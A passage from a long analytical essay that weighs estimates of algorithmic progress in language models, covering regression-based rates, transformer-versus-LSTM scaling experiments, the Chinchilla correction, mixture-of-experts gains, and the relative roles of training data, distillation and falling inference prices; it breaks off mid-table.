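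Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and data sizes from the 2024 paper, with a true rate of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between data size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much hidden quality varies between laboratories, which nobody has measured.

There is some evidence that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the regression gives 0.04. Using the experimental value in the formula divides the growth rate by about nine. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, progress would be about 12% a year instead of 2.7-fold, the halving time would be more than six years, and the total gain would be about 3-fold instead of 22,000-fold. A 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter, by one of the paper's authors, calls this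 potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Whitfill describes the ninefold figure as a first pass, though, and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest one. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over much of that range a flat scaling law and a steep one have similar slopes. That would explain a wrong exponent without any bias from laboratories' choices, but the estimate would still be wrong because the calculation divides by that exponent.

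The fixed-score results are a better reply. They directly compare the compute of models with similar losses, so they don't need an exponent, and even the slowest of them is 1.7-fold a year. They also have selection problems, since they depend on which laboratories published efficient models, but it is hard to see how progress of 12% a year could have produced them. The review also lists a later estimate by Whitfill and two colleagues of 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. Whitfill also found a bug in the 2024 paper's code, but fixing it barely changed the numbers. Updated data have widened the paper's interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The central estimate has so far remained about threefold, but it is far less precise than the original interval implied.

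### One capability score from many benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to how well a model can write software or solve mathematics problems. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are closer to what users care about, but leading models often approach the maximum score on one within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. The paper assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A model's predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as C − D increases, and is 50% when the two are equal. The paper estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

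The next step is to separate the effect of methods from the effect of compute. The paper assumes that

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the researchers looked within families of models that share a training recipe. Three of Meta's Llama families had enough data, with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year.

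The main weakness of this estimate is that k varies with the models used to fit it. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and progress of 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20-fold. The overall range is from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Estimating k from all models at once lowers the central figure to 2.7-fold, but this approach has the problem Whitfill described: newer models use both more compute and better methods, so it attributes gains from better methods to compute. A regression on compute and date together gives 20-fold. Tracking fixed levels of capability gives 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

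All of these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Later experiments contradict this assumption for some of the largest gains. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to test it.

In Epoch AI's review, published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, which correspond to halving times of more than seven years and about six weeks. The range is wide partly because an estimate requires each model's compute, capability and date, and leading companies often keep the compute secret. They disclose even less about post-training, so every estimate in the review misses at least some post-training progress.

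The review's own best guess, which accounts for post-training, is 10-fold progress a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author says the figure might change from day to day. Part of the evidence is a comparison between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Comparing its score with those of other GPT models implies progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

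The author also argues that such different approaches would be unlikely to agree on rapid progress by chance. This is a fair argument that progress is rapid, but the approaches are less independent than they look, because several use the same data and most make the same assumptions. The guess of 10-fold a year also implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though their designs are fairly similar. The author suspects that better data and gains that grow with scale account for much of the difference. A lower figure, perhaps 3-fold to 6-fold a year, seems easier to defend for pretraining methods and data together, while 10-fold is a reasonable but weakly supported guess for everything that goes into a model.

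### Catching up with the frontier

The highest estimates mostly measure catch-up progress rather than frontier progress. In December 2025 the researcher Aaron Scher distinguished the two, which people often treat as one, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has first achieved it. Frontier progress is the increase in the best available capability that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the earlier and later models both exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them.

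Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least training compute that reached each of a series of thresholds on an index averaging ten benchmarks. This compute fell 16-fold per year at the median threshold and nearly 60-fold per year in a weighted average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the compute, a rate of about 40-fold per year.

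Estimates for individual thresholds ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The highest comes from a threshold that xAI's Grok 3 passed first, using an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less, though nobody had made a huge algorithmic advance in that week. One commenter argued that a few wasteful models like Grok 3 accounted for the whole result, but withdrew the point after Scher removed two of them and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. Other objections remain. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models do better partly by using more compute when they answer, which training compute does not include. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

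Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because a follower can train on the leader's outputs and knows that the goal is achievable, while the leader has neither advantage. A 20-fold rate of catch-up is therefore useful for predicting how soon a small company could match today's best model, but a forecaster who applied it to next year's best model would probably overestimate its capability.

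### What a time trend implies about the next architecture

A regression on date estimates the average rate of progress over the whole period. The language data from 2012 to 2023 include the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, so the estimated rate of 2.7-fold a year reflects one change of architecture as well as thousands of smaller improvements. Extending this trend assumes that changes of architecture will remain about as frequent and as large, but a single switch is very little evidence of how often they occur.

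Ho and colleagues estimated the size of the transformer's gain by refitting their equation with an extra factor that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The best fit was a 4.6% reduction, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, that gain is worth two years of progress, with an interval of 14 months to almost four years. The estimate in years is somewhat more trustworthy than the one in compute, because the same exponents convert both the transformer's gain and an ordinary year's progress into compute, so an error in them largely cancels out. But the refitted equation assumes that transformers have the same proportional advantage at every size, and the researchers did not control for the length of text each model could use, which may favour transformers.

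If the next architecture were an advance comparable to the transformer and everyone adopted it at once, capability would jump by about two years' worth of progress. Gradual adoption would look more like a modest speed-up. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, than before it, but the other dates showed only slight differences. They do not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration, and their data could easily have missed a smaller one.

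A fixed-architecture forecast requires an estimate of how fast methods improve when the architecture stays the same. When the researchers fitted only the models that were not transformers, the central halving time was 8.8 months, almost the same as for all models, but the interval was so wide that it included no progress at all. The data also don't show whether new methods shift the scaling curve or make it steeper, because equations in which the exponents change over time fit nearly as well as the preferred one. The two kinds of equation make similar predictions for the models in the data, but their predictions could differ widely for models a thousand times larger.

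Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, came from a new way of training rather than a new architecture, but they still show how well a time trend predicts progress when a new method arrives. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend as it stood at the start of that month. It slightly underestimated the next year's best models, and every model that set a new record after October was a reasoning model. When they let the trend change slope once, the best fit had capability rising almost twice as fast from April 2024. The first reasoning model came out months later, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

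Over five years, uncertainty about the average rate of algorithmic progress matters far more than whether there is another advance like the transformer. Progress would multiply effective compute by 32 at 2-fold a year, by 100,000 at 10-fold and by about 300 million at 50-fold. An extra 7-fold gain from one such advance is small beside those differences, but if it came in a single year, on top of an ordinary 2.7-fold gain, that year would bring three years' worth of progress.

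## Experiments that compare architectures at different amounts of compute

The regression that put the transformer's gain at about 7-fold assumes that the transformer has the same advantage over older designs at every size. Experiments that train both designs on the same text at several sizes suggest that this assumption is wrong. They also suggest that most of the measured progress since 2012 came from two changes that became more valuable as training runs grew.

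### How a gain can grow with compute

Suppose an old and a new design have the same loss floor E, and the reducible loss of each follows a power law in compute. The old design's loss is E + aC^(−k₁) and the new design's is E + bC^(−k₂). If the old design uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C), where f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. Setting the two reducible losses equal gives aC^(−k₁) = b(C/f(C))^(−k₂), and solving for the gain gives

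f(C) = (a/b)^(1/k₂) × C^(1 − k₁/k₂)

When the exponents are equal, the gain does not depend on C. When k₂ is larger than k₁, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by the same factor. The new design can then be worse than the old one in small models and far better in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves like these to LSTMs (a = 39.7, k₁ = 0.067) and to transformers with a recipe from around 2017 (b = 74.9, k₂ = 0.089). An LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP has a reducible loss of 39.7 × (10¹⁷)^(−0.067), or about 2.88. The transformer needs (74.9/2.88)^(1/0.089) FLOP to match it, or about 8 × 10¹⁵, which is about a 13-fold gain in compute efficiency.

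The gain also depends on which of the two models uses the stated compute. The formula assumes it is the LSTM. Assuming instead that it is the transformer, and calculating how much compute an LSTM would need to match it, gives larger numbers because the LSTM improves more slowly as compute increases. The table shows both, calculated from the fitted curves.

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM uses this much | Gain if the transformer uses this much |
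|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 22 | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 70 | 280 |
| 10²² | 220 | 1,300 |

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first tested individual components. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Normalizing the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it made the biggest difference, reducing the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Using the optimizer AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding each token's position by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The choice between three learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

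Together, these gains come to less than their product. Multiplying the separate gains on the way from an LSTM to a modern transformer gives 21.7-fold, but the measured difference between the two is 7.9-fold. In the first version of the paper, four refinements to the transformer gave 1.3-fold together, less than the 3.4-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a complete Model T because the other parts no longer fit the engine, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's contribution.

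A forecaster who adds up published improvements will overestimate the total, partly because papers that propose a method tend to report larger gains than later papers that compare it with others. Many small improvements do exist, but at this size all of them together, including the transformer, account for less than a tenfold gain. This weakens the idea that small improvements in separate parts of model design and training produce a smooth trend.

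### The scaling runs

The researchers next trained transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs ranging from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained every model on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They set the loss floor at 1.9 for all the designs because fitting it separately for each gave nearly that value.

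The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Doubling compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 4.5% in an LSTM and by 6% in an older transformer. This small difference compounds over many doublings.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the scaling curves of the two transformers as parallel, which makes the refinements since 2017 a constant gain of about 1.3 times. But the two exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, differ by more than the reported error on each, so the curves may diverge slightly. If the fitted curves are right, the refinements give about a twofold gain at 10²² FLOP. Either way, eight years of work on the transformer's components changed its scaling law far less than the switch from LSTMs to transformers did.

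### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

The second large gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute (C) into a bigger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model the team trained to demonstrate it. Later work traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the test models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a fixed-length warm-up period.

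With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's fitted law gives one of about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens. According to Hoffmann's law, more than four-fifths of the larger model's reducible loss comes from the shortage of data, and dividing compute between parameters and data as the law recommends would reach the same loss with 3.7 times less compute.

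The gain from correcting Kaplan's rule grows with compute, even though the network and the underlying law stay the same. Kaplan's rule and the corrected one nearly agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, but at 2 × 10²³ FLOP the gain is almost tenfold. Developers could make this correction only once, and the calculation assumes that they would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule at every size. The size of this gain is therefore a poor guide to how much they can expect to gain from future corrections.

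### The total at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute of a leading 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer and a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla rule. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from refinements to the transformer and an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

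The gain of 352 is lower than the 1,300 in the last row of the table because it is for a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule. An older transformer with the right split between model size and data would have a gain of 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300. The Chinchilla calculation therefore affects only how the 1,300 is divided.

A 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold regression estimate, though better data may account for part of the difference. The first version of the paper gave 6,930-fold, as does the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026. The revision roughly halved the estimate, so the gain is best read as somewhere in the thousands.

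### One series of models, two rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues also show that a rate of algorithmic progress can depend almost entirely on the reference algorithm. They imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in compute, which grows each year, with no new inventions. The gain over LSTMs rises by 63% a year because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows, while the gain over dense transformers (ones without separate experts) stays at twofold, so the rate of progress measured against them is zero.

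The first figure is calculated from the exponents. If the transformer's compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for leading models, its gain over an LSTM grows each year by a factor of 4.2^(k₂/k₁ − 1), which is about 1.6 with the older transformer's exponent.

Both rates are correct, but only the second is useful to a developer who already trains transformers. A forecaster who adds a yearly allowance for algorithmic progress to the transformer's scaling law may count the same gain twice. If the allowance is based on comparisons with LSTMs, much of it comes from the transformer's steeper curve, which the scaling law already includes.

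### Does the architecture change the exponent?

Before these experiments, many researchers thought that a better design lowers the curve without making it steeper. The main evidence came from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness and colleagues. They trained word-prediction models on between 0.1% and 40% of a large data set and found about the same exponent, 0.066, for two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and a different recurrent design. In models that predict one character at a time, changing the optimizer shifted the curve by about 5% but barely changed its slope.

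Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, found the same for machine translation. They trained two kinds of transformer and a hybrid, which used a transformer to process the source sentence and an LSTM to generate the translation, on up to 512 million sentence pairs. A single exponent fitted all three designs, and a slightly worse design needed a constant factor more data to match a better one.

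Neither result contradicts Gundlach and colleagues. Hestness and colleagues compared recurrent networks with each other, and Bansal and colleagues tested no pure LSTM and warned that their finding might not hold for very different designs. Both papers also measured how loss falls with data, not with compute. Two designs can improve equally fast with data and still have different compute exponents if one needs its model size to grow faster. In Hestness and colleagues' experiments, with ten times the data, the best two-layer LSTM was about 4.9 times as large and the best four-layer LSTM about 6 times as large.

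The closest precedent is *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), which compares LSTMs and transformers on 23,000 hours of recorded speech. The compute exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, and both designs had the same loss floor. Halving the loss above that floor took 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. LSTMs did better in small models, so a comparison at a single small size would have favoured the design that improves more slowly with compute.

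*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also argues that the largest improvements depend on compute, but its evidence is weaker. It estimates the transformer's gain from the translation results in the paper that introduced the transformer. In one comparison the transformer matched an older system with 23 times less compute, and in a second comparison, at a larger scale, it did so with 52 times less. These results are a useful check on the fitted curves, which would predict gains of about 66 and 130 times over an LSTM with the older systems' compute. The tasks differ and not all the older systems were LSTMs, but the gains are of a similar order and also grow with compute. The comparisons used more than a hundred times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs.

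Sanderson and colleagues also trained small transformers with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two methods that they had classified as compute-dependent, both more efficient forms of attention, were clearly harmful in the smaller model (gains of 0.67 and 0.52, where 1 means no effect) but nearly neutral in the larger one (0.93 and 0.96). Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification. But three methods that they had classified as independent of compute gave a combined gain of 3.5-fold in the smaller model and only 1.8-fold in the larger one, so these gains also depended on size, in the opposite direction. Because the experiment used only two sizes, it can't show whether either change would continue in larger models.

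### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two, based on earlier papers. Forethought points out that later experiments found larger gains that grow with compute.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They found that the gain in compute efficiency from using mixture-of-experts models instead of dense ones rose as a power law in compute, and was larger when each token used a smaller share of the experts. They predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion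 tokens, although the dense model needs about seven times the compute.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) also finds that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with scale. It explains why Aidan Clark and colleagues had predicted in 2022 that dense models would do better above a trillion parameters. Clark's team kept the amount of training data fixed as the models grew, so very large models were badly undertrained, which hurts mixture-of-experts models more. When each model size gets the best amount of data, the advantage keeps growing.

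The paper's fitted curves imply that this gain grows only slowly with compute, from about 16-fold at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 19-fold at 2 × 10²⁰ and 28-fold at 5 × 10²⁵. The LSTM-to-transformer gain would grow more than a hundredfold over the same range. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants of a scaling law and hardly affect its exponents.

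The two sets of experiments found different gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 19-fold at a fiftieth of that compute, but both are more than twofold. A 7-fold gain would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total from 3,360 to about 12,000. But these designs came mostly after 2023, so the correction matters more for measuring progress since then than for explaining the earlier trend. It also means that the zero rate of progress against dense transformers is slightly too low.

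### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by the model sizes and the tokens per parameter. An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a well-trained 2023 transformer. The 1,300-fold gain therefore depends on extrapolating the LSTM curve eight orders of magnitude beyond the data. Nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute, and the straight line on the log-log plot could bend long before that point.

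A small error in the slope would also change the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The speech results show that an error of this size is possible. If the exponents for text had the same ratio as those for speech, the transformer's gain at 2023 compute would be about 170-fold instead of 1,300-fold. The choice of loss floor made much less difference.

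The LSTM may also have been badly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Their recipe came mainly from a 2017 paper about much smaller data sets. That paper recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, the same improvement would otherwise take about eight times the compute, and other settings could matter as much.

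Gundlach and colleagues found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size they tested. In the speech experiments, however, the best LSTMs gained a layer for every 256 units of width. One layer is about right at the sizes Gundlach and colleagues trained, but nobody would train a single-layer LSTM with 10²⁵ FLOP. Better tuning at large sizes would probably make the LSTM's curve steeper and the gain smaller.

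Newer recurrent networks do much better than older LSTMs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared dense transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a whole text in parallel during training. Across 672 runs using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, the xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss for the same compute. Three of the five authors work at NXAI, the company behind the xLSTM, and the comparison used long texts, for which attention needs a lot of compute. Even so, the results suggest that the LSTM's flat curve is probably not caused by recurrence itself, but by how people built LSTMs before 2017. Those older LSTMs are the right reference for measuring past progress, but they are weak evidence of how good other alternatives to the transformer could be.

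Despite these problems, I don't expect better experiments to find that the transformer's gain is the same at every amount of compute. The gap between the curves widens within the range Gundlach and colleagues measured, and experiments on speech show the same pattern, though the exact total is much less certain.

### What this means for the two models of progress

This weakens some of the best evidence for the search model. Two discoveries account for most of the steady trend across architectures, which looks like the result of a steady flow of discoveries because growing compute spread their gains over many years. Using the first version of the paper, Forethought calculates that the innovations between 2017 and 2025 produced a 21,400-fold gain at the compute developers actually used, but would have produced only a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes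 from the transformer. Extending the old trend therefore means assuming that compute will keep growing and that researchers will again find a design with a steeper curve.

The fixed-architecture model forecasts well until the field switches architectures. A scaling law for the 2017 transformer would still describe its modern successor to within about a factor of two in compute. But a forecaster in 2016 who knew the LSTM's scaling curve and the amount of compute available in 2023 would have predicted a loss of about 3.2, when even an older transformer could reach 2.7 with that compute. LSTMs would have needed another five years of compute growth, at 4.2-fold a year, to reach 2.7.

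A design with a steeper scaling curve causes a jump only if it became better than the old one at a much smaller scale than developers were already using, and nobody had tried it. The transformer was such a design, since its fitted curve crosses the LSTM's at only about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, although that figure is also an extrapolation. If developers instead adopt a steeper design as soon as it matches the old one, its gain starts at 1. With exponents like those of the LSTM and the transformer, and compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the gain takes about five years to reach tenfold. Progress would speed up, but no single model would be far above the trend.

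How likely this is to happen again depends on whether researchers can tell from small experiments that a design has a steeper scaling curve. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an account of the work with Sanderson, Josephson (2025) argues that the most important advances can be shown to work only with large amounts of compute. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the largest scale. Josephson replies that what leading companies call a small experiment may now use hundreds of advanced chips. The scaling runs are evidence for Davidson's view, at least for the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues needed only eight older chips and three days to show that its curve was steeper, although they already knew which design to test.

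## How much of the measured progress is better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text to isolate the effect of model design. In practice, developers changed their training text almost as often as their methods. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 mostly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 public data sets drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. If better data explains most of the gain since 2019, modelling progress as a search over algorithms captures the wrong process, and forecasters should worry more about the supply of good text than of inventions.

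### Crossing recipes with data sets

The most direct test came in September 2026 from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his coauthor Han. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public data set. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully documented open model. The data sets range from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 data.

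Comparisons of published models can't separate the effect of better data from the effect of better training recipes, because developers usually change both together. A crossed experiment trains each recipe on each dataset, so any difference between two models with the same recipe comes from the data, apart from chance. Each factor's share of the progress is well defined if new data helps an old recipe about as much as a new one. If a recipe worked only with modern data, the shares would depend on which change came first.

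Patel and Han looked for the best split between model size and data at each of five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every model used the same tokenizer. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, instead of by loss, because the training texts differed. They ran at least three random seeds for each point on the scaling curves.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. These gains equal 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold a year for recipes. Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times as large as the recipe gain, but compute gains multiply, so a logarithmic scale compares them more fairly. On that scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain.

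They also trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, once each. The sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and one for each data set explained 88% of the variation in scores, which suggests that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. The compute figures, however, suggest that the gains overlap. Independent gains would multiply to 44-fold, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The two-thirds share is therefore approximate.

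The choice of benchmarks matters too. Models trained on the Pile, a data set that includes academic papers, code, court opinions and patents, did worse on these tests of ordinary English than models trained on OpenWebText. A programming benchmark might well have reversed the order.

Patel and Han warn that their largest runs used only a tiny fraction of the compute that goes into a leading model. Small models have little capacity, so poor text hurts them more, while a large model may absorb almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large training run would have to repeat many times. And many recipe changes are meant to keep huge runs stable or fit them into memory, which helps little at 10¹⁹ FLOP. These differences probably make data look more important than it is for the largest pretraining runs. On the other hand, the experiment left out AI-written text and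 examples from paid experts, two of the main ways companies now improve their data. It also can't measure the gain from the transformer itself, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

### The case from industry practice

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had proposed almost the same experiment in August 2025 and predicted that data would matter more. He argued that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything left over after compute "algorithmic". His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but far higher benchmark scores. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the benchmark tasks. He suspects that Llama 2 is still better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

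He also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI companies as far as he could tell.

This evidence is suggestive at best, and Millidge himself calls it "theoretically just vibes". Qwen3 was trained on more text as well as better text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality. The spending shows that companies value data, but not how much compute the data replaces.

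The comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describe an older case. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with about a tenth of their compute. If public methods had improved steadily, the later models should have needed less compute than Gopher. Byrnes notes that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books, though DeepMind may also have had better unpublished methods.

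### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training text that an AI system writes. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Both can greatly reduce the training compute reported for the student, partly because researchers usually leave out the teacher's compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute, so the apparent gain of more than thirtyfold comes from counting only the student's.

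Synthetic text raises the same accounting problem. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters paraphrases documents to train models with 14 million to 600 million. The paper excludes the paraphrasing from training compute because it can be done separately. By the usual approximations, writing one token takes about 3.4 × 10⁹ FLOP, and training the largest model on it takes 3.6 × 10⁹. Including the paraphrasing would therefore nearly double the compute per synthetic token for the largest model and raise it about fortyfold for the smallest. Excluding it is reasonable if many models reuse the text, but a forecaster who multiplies the resulting gain by total compute will overestimate progress.

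Distillation mainly helps developers catch up to the frontier faster, and doesn't raise the frontier the way a better architecture does. Epoch AI explains that if the best teacher used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can produce a similar model with less compute, but it doesn't make a more capable model possible at 10²⁵ FLOP. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that smaller companies can effectively multiply their compute severalfold by training on a leader's outputs.

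Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel infers from this that data drives most progress, because a follower can collect a leader's outputs through its public interface but can't copy its private training tricks. However, DeepSeek and others publish many of their methods, so this fast catch-up is only weak evidence about whether data or methods matter more.

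Some methods get more out of the text developers already have. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single model with 300 million parameters, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. Even distilling from a teacher of the same size and design lowered the student's loss. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let models look up passages from their pretraining data while answering questions. On MMLU, this helped about as much as a fivefold increase in compute. These gains came from better methods with the data held fixed, and they suggest that current models fail to learn much of what their training text contains.

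### The falling price of running a model

Distillation may also explain efficiency gains in running models, as opposed to training them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price.

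On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year. For models that anyone can download and run, it fell 4.6-fold. Competition should keep the price of running those models close to its cost, so shrinking profit margins explain less of that fall. Hardware costs dropped by 30% a year, and removing that effect leaves a gain of 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The figure for a test of competition mathematics was 3.3-fold.

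The estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. When the sample includes all downloadable models, the adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond shows no progress. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The cost of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

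*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 3.2-fold figure half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress, and treats the figure's closeness to the pretraining rate as agreement between two measurements. Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence. He attributes the falling price mostly to distilling better and better leading models into small ones. A developer might need 100 billion parameters to reach a certain score when distilling from one model, but only 40 billion when distilling from a better one, and the smaller model is cheaper to run.

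One commenter objected that distillation should help only once, because after every small model has a teacher, small and large models improve together and the gap between them stays the same. Byrnes replied that small models would still reach scores that used to require bigger ones, and the commenter largely accepted the point. *The Price of Progress* counts distillation and better data as algorithmic progress, so its result is compatible with Byrnes's explanation but doesn't test it. If he is right, prices will keep falling at this rate only while someone keeps training better teachers, and the rate doesn't indicate what those teachers will cost.

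### Byrnes's five categories and the nanochat check

Byrnes divides progress into five categories, only some of which he can put numbers on.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
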